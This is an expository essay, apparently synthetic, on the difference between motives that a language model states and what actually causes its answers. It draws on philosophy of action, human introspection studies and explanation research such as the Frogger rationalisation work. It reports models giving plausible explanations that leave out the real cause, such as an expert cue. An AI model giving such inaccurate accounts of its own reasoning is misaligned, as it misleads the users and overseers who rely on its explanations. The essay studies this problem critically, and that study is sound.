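# Stated motives as communication between people and AI models

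## What a stated motive is, and how it differs from a cause

A stated motive is a sentence that explains what an agent did by giving what it wanted, valued or weighed, such as "I left early because I wanted to catch the last train." People rely on such sentences to understand one another, and they now also ask for them from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text. A model that has just recommended a medicine or a flat will explain its recommendation fluently and immediately if asked. Developers also give models reasons, in documents called model specifications or constitutions that set out how a model should behave and often why.

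How much a listener learns from a stated motive depends partly on whether it names what caused the action. It may instead name something else that makes the action look sensible, and the wording is usually the same in both cases. Philosophers and social scientists studied this difference in humans for decades, and most of the distinctions that matter for language models come from their work.

### How a model answers, and how it explains the answer

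A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred runs, called forward passes. In each pass, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer produces the probabilities. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines these transformations by adjusting the network's internal settings, called weights, until the network predicts existing text well. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

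Suppose a buyer gives an AI model the details of two condos and asks it to pick one. The model picks condo A. When the buyer asks why, the model writes that it chose A for the natural light. A tester then edits the listing so that A is dark, changes nothing else, and asks again in a fresh conversation. The model still picks A. The tester restores the light and raises A's price, and the model switches to B. Natural light is a good reason to choose a condo, but it made no difference to this choice, while the price did.

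This could happen because the letter A came out of one computation and the explanation comes out of later forward passes, whose input is the conversation so far: the two listings, the answer A and the question "why?". Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that the information that explains an answer may well be in the model's weights and activations, but nothing guarantees that the explaining computation uses it. That computation could instead work backwards from the answer, inferring that whoever chose A wanted light, because A is sunny and many people in the training text chose homes for the light.

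The condo sentence is a self-explanation, meaning text in which a model explains its own output. The model wrote it after choosing, so it cannot have influenced the choice. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer, and every token of it goes back into the input. If the model first writes three sentences about windows and then picks A, those sentences may have helped to produce the pick, and a tester can edit them to see whether the pick changes. They may still leave things out. For example, the price could push the model towards A through its activations while the model writes about windows. Motives can also appear in a description decoded from activations, where researchers use a separate tool to put into words the numbers that the network computed during the choice.

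### Reasons that justify, reasons that motivate, and causes

"The reason" for a choice can mean what justifies it or what motivated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a justifying reason, which philosophers usually call "normative", because it counts in favour of the tax. If she introduces the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the company's profit is her motivating reason, the consideration she acts on. That profit does nothing to justify the tax. Her motive doesn't weaken the obesity argument, so she can cite that argument publicly without saying anything false about the tax's health effects.

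A motivating reason need not be true. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it is what explains the killing. The encyclopedia's article uses this case to separate explanatory reasons from the other two kinds. A model that misread a listing and thought a north-facing condo faced south would be in a similar position.

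Many philosophers once took a motivating reason to be a mental state, such as a desire or a belief. Most now take it to be the fact or supposed fact that the agent responds to, since Othello's thoughts are about Desdemona and hardly about his own beliefs. On the newer view, a motivating reason for choosing a condo would be its price, not a feeling about its price. This removes one obstacle to saying that models have motivating reasons, but another remains, because most accounts still require the agent to believe or know the consideration.

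A cause of an answer is something else again: a factor that, if somebody changes it while holding all else fixed, changes the answer or its probability. Write Y for the answer and X for the factor. Then X is a cause of Y if, for some pair of values x and x',

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y = y | do(X = x'))

The "do" means that someone sets X to the value, rather than collecting cases in which X happens to have it. Sunny condos tend to cost more, so a researcher who only looked through a model's past choices might notice that it usually picks the darker home and conclude that it avoids light, when it was choosing by price. Editing only the light removes the correlation between light and price. In the running example, P(A) is the same under do(light = bright) and do(light = dim), but it is much lower under do(price = high) than under do(price = low).

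Language models suit this test far better than people do. Nobody can rerun a person's decision with one fact altered and the memory of the first attempt wiped. Eftekharizadeh did the equivalent with 2,116 multiple-choice questions, putting each to a model twice, once plain and once with an added sentence reporting that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. The effect of the sentence is

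P(answer = X | cue) − P(answer = X | no cue)

where X is the wrong option that the sentence names. The subtraction matters, because the models lean towards early options anyway and gave the wrong answer in question about 22 per cent of the time with no prompting. The expert sentence raised that rate by 68.3, 63.8 and 65.0 percentage points in three models. It was plainly a cause. Yet when Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen as they did, the explanations credited the expert in 1.8 per cent of items or fewer in three of the four models he tested, and in 6.4 per cent in the fourth. The three models with the published effects have between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so the exact rates may not carry over to leading systems.

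The intervention test establishes that the expert cue caused the answer and that the explanation left it out. Eftekharizadeh rightly avoids concluding that the cue played no part in producing the explanation. The computation that produced it might have used the cue without naming it, and the transcript would look identical.

A null result in this test holds only for the values and background that the tester tried. If the two condos had cost the same, light might have decided the choice. If A were both sunnier and larger than B, and either advantage were enough, removing only the light advantage would not change the choice, even though light and size together decided it. A positive result can also mislead. If mentioning sunlight makes a listing longer and the model favours long listings, editing out the sunlight would change the choice, but "I chose it for the light" would still misdescribe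 why the model chose it.

### Having a reason and acting because of it

The philosopher Donald Davidson set the terms for most later work on reasons and causes in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, which may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls the pair a "primary reason". For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Unknown to him, he also alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action under different descriptions, and his reason explains it under the first description but not the second.

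A reason explains an action by showing what the agent saw in it, but Davidson argued that the reason the agent acted on must also have caused the action. His opponents thought the first condition was enough. He replied that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that reason playing any part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She might recognise both reasons but act on only one. Both make the hoovering intelligible, so intelligibility can't determine which one she acted on. Without some such account as causation, Davidson argued, nobody has explained what "because" adds when we say that someone acted because of a reason.

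Davidson considered the suggestion that a reason explains an act by placing it in a wider pattern. For example, when a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, an observer who learns that he is signalling understands the gesture. But the driver's knowing that he ought to signal shows only that he had a reason to raise his arm, not that he raised it for that reason. Opponents had also objected that causal claims rest on general laws, which people learn by induction, while a person ordinarily knows her own reasons without induction. Davidson agreed that explanations by reasons do not cite such laws but held that they still invoke causes.

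The condo case is Davidson's point with the uncertainty taken out. Light is a reason to choose A, the model chose A, and the light was not why. (Davidson called every explanation by an agent's reasons a "rationalization", with no hint of pretence. The word has a different use below: a rationalisation is an account that makes an act look sensible without having to report how it came about.)

### Anscombe's question "why?"

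Davidson was answering Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, among others. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the agent replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of the body on falling asleep. Nor does it apply if the reply gives only a cause, or only evidence that the thing will happen. But it does apply if the agent replies "For no particular reason". Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, quotes her comparison to asking how much money someone has in his pocket, which is a fair question even when he has none.

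Anscombe counts motives among the answers to this question, but writes, "A motive is not a cause at all." A mental cause is what people describe when asked what produced an action, such as a noise they heard or an image that crossed their minds. People who give a motive are interpreting the action. Revenge relates it to a past harm, friendship characterizes the act, and a purpose relates it to something in the future. On Singh's reading, Anscombe takes this interpretive explanation to be a distinct kind of explanation, whereas Davidson thinks it reduces to a special case of causal explanation.

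Anscombe thought that a motive only interprets an action, but she did not think that a speaker could make any motive true by announcing it. She held that an agent who does one thing in order to bring about another must treat "but that won't happen if you do this" as incompatible with having that intention. Someone who picks a condo so that the buyer will have light, and who picks it just as readily on hearing that it has none, fails that condition. The model's explanation that it chose A "for the natural light" therefore fares badly on Anscombe's view too, without any premise about causes.

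In another of her examples, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the shopper's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. A chain of thought that sets out a plan is a little like the shopper's list, and an explanation given afterwards is much more like the detective's. The comparison is loose, since a model can also write a chain of thought that doesn't affect its answer.

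Philosophers have not settled the dispute between Davidson and Anscombe. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson needs the idea that some reasons move an agent more strongly than others, and that his opponents can use the same idea to identify which reason the agent acted on, without mentioning causes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, agrees that opponents have met Davidson's original challenge, but defends his conclusion on the grounds that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions and looks like a staggering coincidence if they don't. *No Intentions in the Brain* sets out problems for causal theories. Their defenders must explain how mental states can make a difference in a physical world, and what it is for a reason to cause an action "in the right way", which Davidson himself gave up trying to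 explain. The listing whose mention of sunlight worked only by making the text longer is an example of causing in the wrong way.

Much of the debate over whether reasons are causes can stay unsettled for language models. *Levels and kinds of explanation* prefers not to call reasons causes, but still allows that someone who had not wanted to ask a question would not have raised her hand. That is enough for studying models, because experiments can test whether a consideration made a difference to a choice, and people on either side of the debate can accept the result.

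### Motives as acceptable answers

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills took a different approach in 1940. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society credits him with shifting sociologists' attention from motives as forces that start or sustain conduct to the words people use to justify conduct to others. On this view, a motive is an answer that people in a particular social setting accept when somebody questions an act. House-hunters may say they chose a house for "the light" or "the schools", but they do not say "the number on the door", even if the number did catch their eye. Listeners also take the stated motive as a sign of what the speaker will do next.

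Mills's idea fits language models rather well. A model learns from what people have written, including a great many accepted answers to "why?" for different occasions, so one would expect it to give the answer that suits the setting, whether or not it can find out what moved its choice. The idea's weakness, which the encyclopedia also notes, is that it treats human conduct as if nothing motivated it. The sociologist Colin Campbell has objected strongly to the approach. Mills can explain why the model writes "natural light" but not why it picked A.

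### Reasons and the history behind them

A correct answer to "why did it pick A?" can give either a reason or the background to that reason. In *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, Knobe and Malle consider two explanations of why Jessie punished her son. One is that she thought he had broken the window, which is a reason because it could have figured in her own thinking. The other is that she is a tyrant. No one reasons "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son", so this explanation belongs to what Knobe and Malle call the causal history of her reason, the background that explains why she had that reason or why it weighed so much with her. Similarly, a student may tidy her desk because she thinks it will help her study, while her parents' insistence on order is part of the causal history.

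The same distinction applies to AI models. "Because A was cheaper" has the form of a reason, while "because the developer fine-tuned it on the choices of thrifty buyers" has the form of a causal history, and both can be true of the same choice. A model that mentions the price but not its training is not thereby hiding anything, just as Jessie would not be by mentioning the window. A leaning towards whichever option comes first is only a cause. The expert sentence in Eftekharizadeh's experiment is harder to classify, because an expert's opinion is a decent reason to choose an option, so a model that acted on it could have cited it but mostly did not.

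Knobe and Malle argue that people explaining their own behaviour give reasons more often than onlookers do, partly because they know their reasons "or believe they know" them. That belief is sometimes mistaken. A model that writes in the first person has learned the same habit, and its explanations take the form of reasons even when only an account of what caused its behaviour would be true.

### Whether a model can have motives at all

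People see motives almost everywhere, so their judgement is not a reliable guide to whether a system has one. *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) describes an everyday framework in which people explain intentional actions by reasons and all other behaviour by mere causes. People readily apply this framework to computers, and even to triangles moving on a screen. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg) gives the example of a translation system that keeps translating "doctor" with masculine forms. Its users credit it with a "belief" that doctors are men, though it has no explicit beliefs. Malle also finds that people call an action intentional only if the agent has a desire, a belief, an intention, the skill to carry out the action and awareness of doing so. If a motive requires all five, whether models have motives cannot yet be settled, because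 there is no agreed test for awareness.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way round this, which he called the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. If such predictions keep succeeding, then for Dennett the system really does have beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. An observer who had seen the edited listings would best predict the condo model's behaviour by supposing that it wants to save the buyer money, so on Dennett's view it does want that, regardless of what it writes about windows.

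A dispositional reading leads to much the same conclusion. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that to say a man boasted from vanity is to say that he tends to do whatever he thinks will win admiration when he sees a chance to win it, not to report an inner push just before he spoke. Davidson notes the usual objection, which he thinks may be fair, that a man who boasts from vanity may do so only once. The objection has less force for a model, because a researcher can give it the same choice a thousand times with variations. Curry (2018) defends Ryle in *Beliefs as inner causes*, arguing that there is no good evidence that anyone means beliefs as inner causes even in everyday talk about people, and that experiments by Malle and others fit Ryle's picture of beliefs as patterns of living.

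Another view is that the model only voices a character. It learned to continue text by many writers, and fine-tuning made it write as one helpful assistant. On this view, the "I" in "I chose it for the light" refers to the assistant much as the "I" in a novel refers to the narrator, and the stated motive is no evidence about the system that produces the text. The view is useful because it allows for a character who loves light and a system that selects by price. It is less convincing as a reason to stop asking about motives, because something about the listings still determined which condo the buyer got.

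From here on, a model has a motive in a minimal sense only: a consideration that systematically steers its choices. It has to be a consideration, something that speaks for or against an option and could serve as an answer to "why?", and this excludes the order of the options. It has to steer, so that changing it moves the choice in the direction it speaks for:

P(A | do(A is cheaper)) > P(A | do(A is dearer))

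This also has to hold across many pairs of condos and many wordings of the listings, which rules out accidental influences such as one listing being longer. The definition makes no claim about experience or about desires in the network. Readers who find it too minimal to call a "motive" can substitute "steering consideration" without changing the meaning.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

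Researchers judge explanations of a model's output by their plausibility, which is how convincing they seem to people, and their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect the process that produced the output. The two are easy to confuse. Both are matters of degree. For example, an explanation may be only partly faithful because it names a real cause but omits a bigger one.

The light explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Most buyers would accept it, but the edited listings show that it is wrong about this choice. Suppose the buyer had said at the start that price didn't matter and that she badly wanted sunny rooms. "I chose A because it was cheaper" would then seem absurd to her, perhaps even a malfunction, although it would be the faithful answer. Training models by rewarding the explanations that buyers liked would, in this case, reward the unfaithful one.

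Jacovi and Goldberg add a complication from systems that explain a decision by highlighting words. In the design they criticise, one part of the system selects some words from a text, and a second part makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlight faithful because the second part had nothing else to go on. They imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and regrets that it is so short. The first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classes the review as negative and passes on the word "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" reverses the prediction. The explanation is faithful by the usual definition, but it suggests to a user that the system innocently misread "disappointed" and doesn't show that "Iran" determined the prediction.

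The Iran case is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in systems that researchers had built. They trained a separate program to guess a system's decision from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On a task of sorting news stories into four categories, the program matched one system's decisions 35 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. The highlights therefore carried information in a form that a person looking at the words would miss, and the usual definition of faithfulness does not rule this out. Jacovi and Goldberg do not take the result as proof that the predicting part of the system uses the pattern.

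## How well people know their own motives

People can also give plausible but unfaithful explanations of their choices. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by setting up a choice so that they know something about its cause and then asking the chooser to explain it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known paper on the subject, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

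### Influences that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. The shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers look along the row from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen every pair.

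Since the stockings were identical, a shopper who said they chose a pair for its finer knit was certainly wrong. The evidence that position influenced the choice is weaker for any individual shopper, because it comes from the group as a whole. Some shoppers would have picked the same pair even if it hadn't been on the far right, and the experiment can't identify them.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of answers the experimenters were aiming for, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third of the students agreed. For some words,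 though, far more students agreed than the pairs could plausibly have influenced.

People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

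Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. They also conceded that the influences were partial. If a cue raises the rate of an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the people who give that answer would have done so anyway, so a student who attributes her answer to her mother's laundry habits may be right.

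### Shared theories, and the comparison with observers

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people, unable to observe the causes of their choices, explain them by judging which factors would plausibly lead to such a choice, using theories about behaviour that they share with others in their culture. For example, a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party says that he liked the people there. On this account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that no one he strongly disliked was at this one. He may well be right, because the theory is often right.

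If this proposal is right, an observer who has only heard the situation described should give the same explanations as the person who made the choice, and be right equally often, because both have the same theories. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters independently varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. A fact's actual effect was the average rating with it minus the average rating without it. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much a person's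 attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where the culture is clear about what should count, and hopeless about the rest. Observers did as well as the readers in both cases, and their predictions about intelligence correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-awareness than accuracy. To show privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer lacks, a person must do better than the observer:

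first-person advantage = accuracy of self-reports − accuracy of observers' reports

In this experiment, the readers had roughly no advantage over the observers. The close match between the two groups is good evidence that they used similar theories, but weaker evidence that the readers had no other information.

### Explanations from a divided brain

Experiments on split-brain patients can show more directly that an explanation was made up. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere, which receives what appears on the right of the visual field. The right hemisphere receives what appears on the left and controls the left hand. From the 1960s, Michael Gazzaniga showed a word or picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it on one side of the visual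 field too briefly for the patient to look across.

*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a boy known as P.S., who could read with either hemisphere but speak only with the left. He could respond to words flashed to his right hemisphere but could not name them. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts one such test, in which the words were "stand up". P.S. stood up. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

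*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a patient who saw a chicken claw with his left hemisphere and a snow scene with his right. When he pointed to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked about both, he explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He was right about the chicken and invented the reason for the shovel, but he gave both explanations in the same matter-of-fact way.

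In these experiments the researchers chose the cause themselves and kept it from the part of the brain that produced the explanation. One trial is therefore enough to show that a person can give a sensible motive, apparently sincerely, without any information about what moved him. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains do this, since their hemispheres can share information. P.S. was unusual even among split-brain patients. He had severe convulsions at about age two and developed language in both hemispheres. The 1977 report warns that his case shows what can exist rather than what is normal.

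P.S. could also spell out answers from his right hemisphere with Scrabble letters. When asked this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race". When asked aloud soon afterwards, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess." The answers from his two hemispheres differed even though he was only stating a wish, not explaining an action.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They used a card trick to address this gap. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive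 face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, in some trials, asked participants why they had chosen it. In three trials, he used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

Participants noticed the swap as it happened in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they reported in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike, though unlimited time to choose helped somewhat. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a swap. When the same researchers later swapped samples of food and drink, tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps.

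When asked for their reasons, people explained why they had chosen the face in the photograph they were holding, although they had actually chosen the other one. Some cited a feature that only the face in front of them had, such as dark hair when they had chosen the blonde, which cannot have been why they chose as they did. Others praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so their original choice still had some influence on their answer. Many said only that she had a nice face, which might be true of either woman. Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty.

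By swapping the face a person had chosen for another, Johansson and colleagues could catch individuals in error, which Nisbett and Wilson mostly could not do by comparing groups. The experiment doesn't establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, that people invent most of their reasons even for real choices and that truthful reporting is the claim that needs an argument. A woman who really did choose several faces for their eyes would explain those choices truthfully, and she might still praise the eyes of the wrong face when a trusted experimenter handed it to her. But the result does show that a listener can't tell true explanations from false ones by how detailed or confident they are. The choices were also quick and unimportant, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps at once if their task had been to look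 for them.

### Objections to the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions soon drew criticism. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review of earlier research selective and argued that the results of their own experiments could reflect demand characteristics, cues in an experiment about the answers the experimenter expects. In the stockings study, for example, the question "which is the best quality?" implies that one pair is better, and a shopper who has named one is under some pressure to justify the choice. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

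A second problem is that most participants saw only one version of the materials. Students who read the description of the crib never read the story without it, so they couldn't observe the difference the experimenters calculated between groups and had to guess how they would have reacted to the other version. They guessed poorly, but guessing about a story one hasn't read is a different task from reporting what one felt.

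The statistics were also fragile, because each correlation in the job-applicant study compares group averages across only five facts. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.11 from five points is compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to 0.90. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* points out that the comparison with observers can also mislead, because the two groups can give similar answers for more than one reason. A reader who remembers exactly why she found the applicant intelligent will score the same as an observer with a correct theory. Observers may even have formed their theories by noticing their own past reactions.

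The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in reply that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what people are asked to report and when. People can report information they were attending to, either by thinking aloud while they work or by recalling it immediately afterwards. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 in her head can accurately report the intermediate results. Reports become unreliable when people never attended to the information, when time has passed, or when the question asks them to generalise or explain why, because they then have to infer what is missing. The stockings study meets the first and last of these conditions, since the shoppers probably never thought about position and the interviewer asked them why.

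### Comparing reported weights with revealed weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, returned to the question with better tools. In five studies with 1,144 people in all, they looked at choices in which a person weighs several attributes against each other. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, using a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the simplest model of such a choice, the value of home A is

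V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where a₁ is A's score on the first attribute and w₁ is how much the person cares about that attribute. The person picks the home with the higher value. Given enough choices, a researcher can work backwards to the weights that fit them best. For example, someone who keeps giving up space for a quiet street has a large weight on traffic. Morris and colleagues then asked participants how much they had cared about each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights that their choices revealed. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models.

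Stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

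People described less accurately how they had combined the attributes. They might have weighed every attribute as in the formula, decided by one attribute, given equal weight to all the attributes they cared about, or counted the attributes on which each home was better. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. Only 40 per cent of participants had used the full weighted formula. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they probably marked some accurate reports as wrong.

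Morris and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Their observers saw all 100 of another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The choosers still described their own weights more accurately. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The job-applicant study had not found this first-person advantage. The advantage may come from people's memory of past choices and knowledge of their own tastes rather than from introspection. Morris and colleagues think these explanations are unlikely to account for all of it, because accuracy was unrelated to experience with renting homes or watching films, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically.

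The conditions favoured self-knowledge. The tables listed every attribute, the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the questions afterwards covered only those attributes and ways of combining them. Nobody asked whether a home's position on the screen had affected the choice. A participant could have accurately described how much weight she gave each attribute and still missed an influence of the kind Nisbett and Wilson studied.

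### Which motives people report well

People are good at reporting how much they cared about features they compared deliberately, especially if asked soon afterwards. They can also report what they were attending to and what they intended. Nisbett and Wilson, whose paper is often read as denying this, thought that people know their own plans, feelings and focus of attention better than observers do. They doubted only that people can observe how these produce a choice. They also expected professionals whose training specifies what should count, such as university admissions officers, to report fairly well how much weight they gave each factor, though they attributed this to remembering the rules.

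People are bad at reporting influences that don't look like reasons, such as the order of the options, a recently memorised word or the presence of other people. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, but their participants denied this influence however they were asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to have similar trouble reporting the influence of things that didn't happen. If a colleague never greets someone, she may sense that he dislikes her but attribute that impression to a remark he made, because a remark is easier to recall than the absence of a greeting.

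This resembles the distinction between considerations and mere causes but doesn't match it exactly. Hair and smiles are good reasons for finding a face attractive, yet people still cited the wrong ones after the photos were swapped. The instruction to stand up was a good reason to stand, but P.S. could not report it because it never reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech.

A single verdict on human self-knowledge would average over all these cases, so it would depend mostly on which ones the researcher had picked. It would also hide large differences between people. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how much self-insight people believed they had.

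## The argument that plausible motives are enough for communication

People go on asking one another for motives even though the answers are often wrong about causes. Some AI researchers have argued that machines could communicate with people in the same way. Step by step, their argument is:

1. People coordinate by telling one another their motives.
2. What they say is often not a report of what caused them to act.
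3. Listeners still gain from hearing it.
4. A machine's statements can play the same part for a human listener.
5. So a machine's stated motives can be useful even if they don't report what caused its behaviour.

The conclusion as worded is modest, since a single useful case would make it true. Anyone who wants to design machines based on this conclusion needs a stronger claim, that plausible motives are enough for people and machines to work together. Whether this stronger claim is true depends on what listeners gain from a stated motive and whether a machine can provide it.

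### Explaining a game of Frogger

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues first made the argument in full for AI in *Rationalization* (posted in 2017, published in 2018). They began by observing that people sometimes lack conscious access to their reasons and make up a plausible explanation when pressed. Listeners still accept such explanations as "some lay insight into the mind of the other". Ehsan and colleagues proposed that a machine should likewise explain its behaviour as if a human had done the same thing.

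They tried this on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. A program can learn the game by trying moves and collecting rewards. It learns a number called a Q-value for each move in each situation, which estimates how much reward will follow. "This move had the highest Q-value" would correctly explain what the program did, but most people wouldn't understand it.

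To get better explanations, the researchers asked 12 people on three continents to think aloud while playing. The players then matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, which produced 225 annotated actions. From these the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences like the players' for particular situations. They used it to produce a sentence for every possible triple

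(s₁, a, s₂)

where s₁ is the layout of the board and the frog's position before the move, a is the move, and s₂ is the situation afterwards. A neural network of a kind then common in machine translation learned to turn these triples into sentences. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the triple as a string of symbols and converts it into numbers, and the other half, the decoder, writes out a sentence word by word.

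The researchers held back a fifth of the examples for testing. For each test case, they found the sentence in the grammar most similar to the network's output. They counted the output as accurate if the rule behind that sentence was the right one for the situation.

| Share of the map filled with cars and logs | Translation network | Always using the commonest rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
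| 25% | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The network learned which remarks suit which situations. But "accuracy" here means agreement with what a human player would say, not with what the program computed. The network never received the Q-values, and its training sentences covered every possible move, including any the program would never make. Two programs that jumped left for different reasons would get the same explanation. The network therefore comes very close to implementing Mills's idea of a motive as an accepted answer.

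In a second experiment, 53 people imagined sheltering in a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots crossing a redrawn Frogger course with mixed success. The robots moved identically, but one gave the network's explanations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers that rated its options. Participants then ranked the robots by how satisfying they found what each expressed. The explaining robot received the most first-place rankings, and the numerical robot received the most last-place rankings. One participant felt that the explaining robot was like a friend, while another complained that it talked too much.

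Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that the explanations need not reflect the program's true decision process, that the method trades accuracy for speed, and that users who need something deeper may have to get it by other means. They required an explanation to give "some amount of insight into what the agent is doing", but neither experiment measured how much insight people gained. For future work, they suggested gradually adding errors to the explanations to see how inaccurate they could become before people lost confidence. If people stayed confident despite many errors, their confidence would be a poor measure of what they learn from the explanations.

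### Satisfaction and understanding

The same group put the argument most plainly a year later in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues wrote that people communicate effectively by "verbalizing plausible motivations", even when the words don't correspond to any consciously accessible part of the decision process. They cite work by the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor on consciousness and mental representation, which may support the premise about speakers but is not evidence that listeners gain anything.

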